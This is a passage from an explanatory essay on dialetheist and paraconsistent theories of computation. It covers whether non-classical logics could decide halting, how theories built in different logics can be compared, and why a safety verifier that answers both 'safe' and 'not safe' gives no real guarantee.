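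The machines also combine states and symbols from different possibilities. A machine that might be in state A reading 0 or in state B reading 1 also behaves as if it were in state A reading 1. Agudelo and Carnielli's second model avoids this by splitting the machine into separate copies, one for each possible course of the computation. Some instructions apply only if the copies differ. This model can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, because it can try all possible certificates at once and detect whether any copy succeeds.

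Such a machine could feasibly verify one pass through a ReLU network exactly. But Agudelo and Carnielli acknowledge that quantum mechanics does not directly provide an operation that detects differences between copies. An ordinary machine can simulate all the copies, though perhaps very slowly, so halting remains undecidable for these machines.

### Comparing two theories of computation

A dialetheist might reply that these are classical results about classical machines. Meadows and Weber consider when two mathematicians who use different logics can compare their theories of computation. They call a logic and its basic mathematical axioms, taken together, a *framework*.

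Changing the logic can change how sets and numbers behave. In classical logic, the intersection of a set $a$ with itself is just $a$. Without contraction, belonging to $a$ twice can be a stronger condition than belonging to it once, so the intersection may differ from $a$. In an arithmetic based on a relevant logic, a number can be both equal and unequal to another number without $0 = 1$ following, and the theory can have models with only finitely many numbers. Meadows and Weber ask whether someone who counts pebbles with this arithmetic is counting in the usual sense.

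Accepting the same sentence is therefore weak evidence that people agree. *Ultrafinitism*, which rejects even very large finite numbers, is an extreme example. Meadows and Weber remark that, on this view, all programs halt. An ultrafinitist can then "decide halting" by always answering yes, but that answer doesn't help an engineer whose program is still running.

Translating one framework into another doesn't settle a dispute either. Meadows and Weber give the example of two set theorists who share classical logic but disagree about whether a certain very large set exists. The one who accepts the set can build a model of the other's theory, but the other still thinks the theory used to build that model is false.

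Meadows and Weber conclude that comparison requires agreement about most of the natural numbers. At a minimum, they want the two frameworks to prove the same "eventually" claims, such as the claim that a given program halts. With that much agreement, a proposed decider can be tested. If a dialetheist writes a program `d` and claims to prove that it decides halting, both sides can build `twist` from `d` and run `d` on `twist`.

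If `d` answers no, `twist` stops, and both the dialetheist and the classical mathematician can watch it stop. The dialetheist can defend that answer only by claiming that `twist` also does not stop. If `d` answers yes, `twist` loops forever, and the dialetheist must claim that it also stops. This is an "eventually" claim that the classical mathematician will not accept. By Meadows and Weber's standard, the two frameworks are then no longer comparable, and the dialetheist has not shown that anything decides halting in the ordinary sense.

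### A blocked proof is not a decider

Nobody has written a program like `d`, and being unable to prove that none exists would not help anyone write one. The logics in the table are also weaker than classical logic. They have no rules that classical logic lacks, so anything provable in them from classically true axioms is also provable classically.

Classical mathematics proves that no program decides halting. If classical mathematics is consistent, a weaker logic cannot prove the opposite from the same axioms. To argue that some program does decide halting, a dialetheist has to add an axiom that is classically false, such as the principle that every process one can apparently describe is a computation. The argument would then depend on that axiom, and the weaker logic would only stop any resulting contradictions from implying every statement.

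Weber and Cano-Jorge leave open whether Hilbert's problem might have a positive solution after all, but they do not claim to have a decider. They write that the prospects for an inconsistent theory of computation "remain mostly undeveloped".

### A verifier that answers both "safe" and "not safe"

Suppose a verifier may print "safe" (meaning clean), "not safe" or both. As before, the program `c` outputs the forbidden word if the verifier certifies it and something harmless if the verifier rejects it. If the verifier prints only one answer, it is still wrong about `c`.

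The programmer must also decide what `c` does if the verifier prints both. If `c` then outputs the word, anyone who relied on "safe" has released an unsafe program. If `c` outputs something harmless, "not safe" was a false alarm. Either way, "both" functions as a third possible answer, and `c` responds to it with one definite output.

A cautious company would release a program only if the verifier prints "safe" alone, so it would treat "both" the same as "don't know". The verifier may then be sound, but it is incomplete, and classical logic already allows verifiers that are sound but incomplete.

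A dialetheist can reply that "both" is more informative than "don't know", because it means that `c` really is safe and not safe. But if that is possible, a certificate of "safe" no longer rules out "not safe", which is what the user needs it to do. Meadows and Weber note that in a paraconsistent setting, "every output is acceptable" does not exclude "some output is not acceptable". A user with a proof that the word will never appear may still see it appear. Weber and Cano-Jorge raise a similar problem for numerical answers. If the correct answer is both 1 and 0, it seems to follow that $1 = 0$.

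A better reply is that true contradictions are rare. A dialetheist can hold that they affect only odd programs like `c`, and that for ordinary programs "safe" excludes harm in the usual way. Many logicians who reject classical logic in general still use it where they expect no paradoxes. Weber defends a more radical position in *True, Untrue, Valid, Invalid, Provable, Unprovable* (2024), allowing contradictions even in the theory of truth and proof while acknowledging very significant technical challenges.

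Even if contradictions are rare, the company needs to know whether the program it wants to release is ordinary. No algorithm can find every disguised copy of the verifier, but the company can use only programs it can show contain no such copy, such as those that end with an output filter. A classical verifier can also certify those programs.
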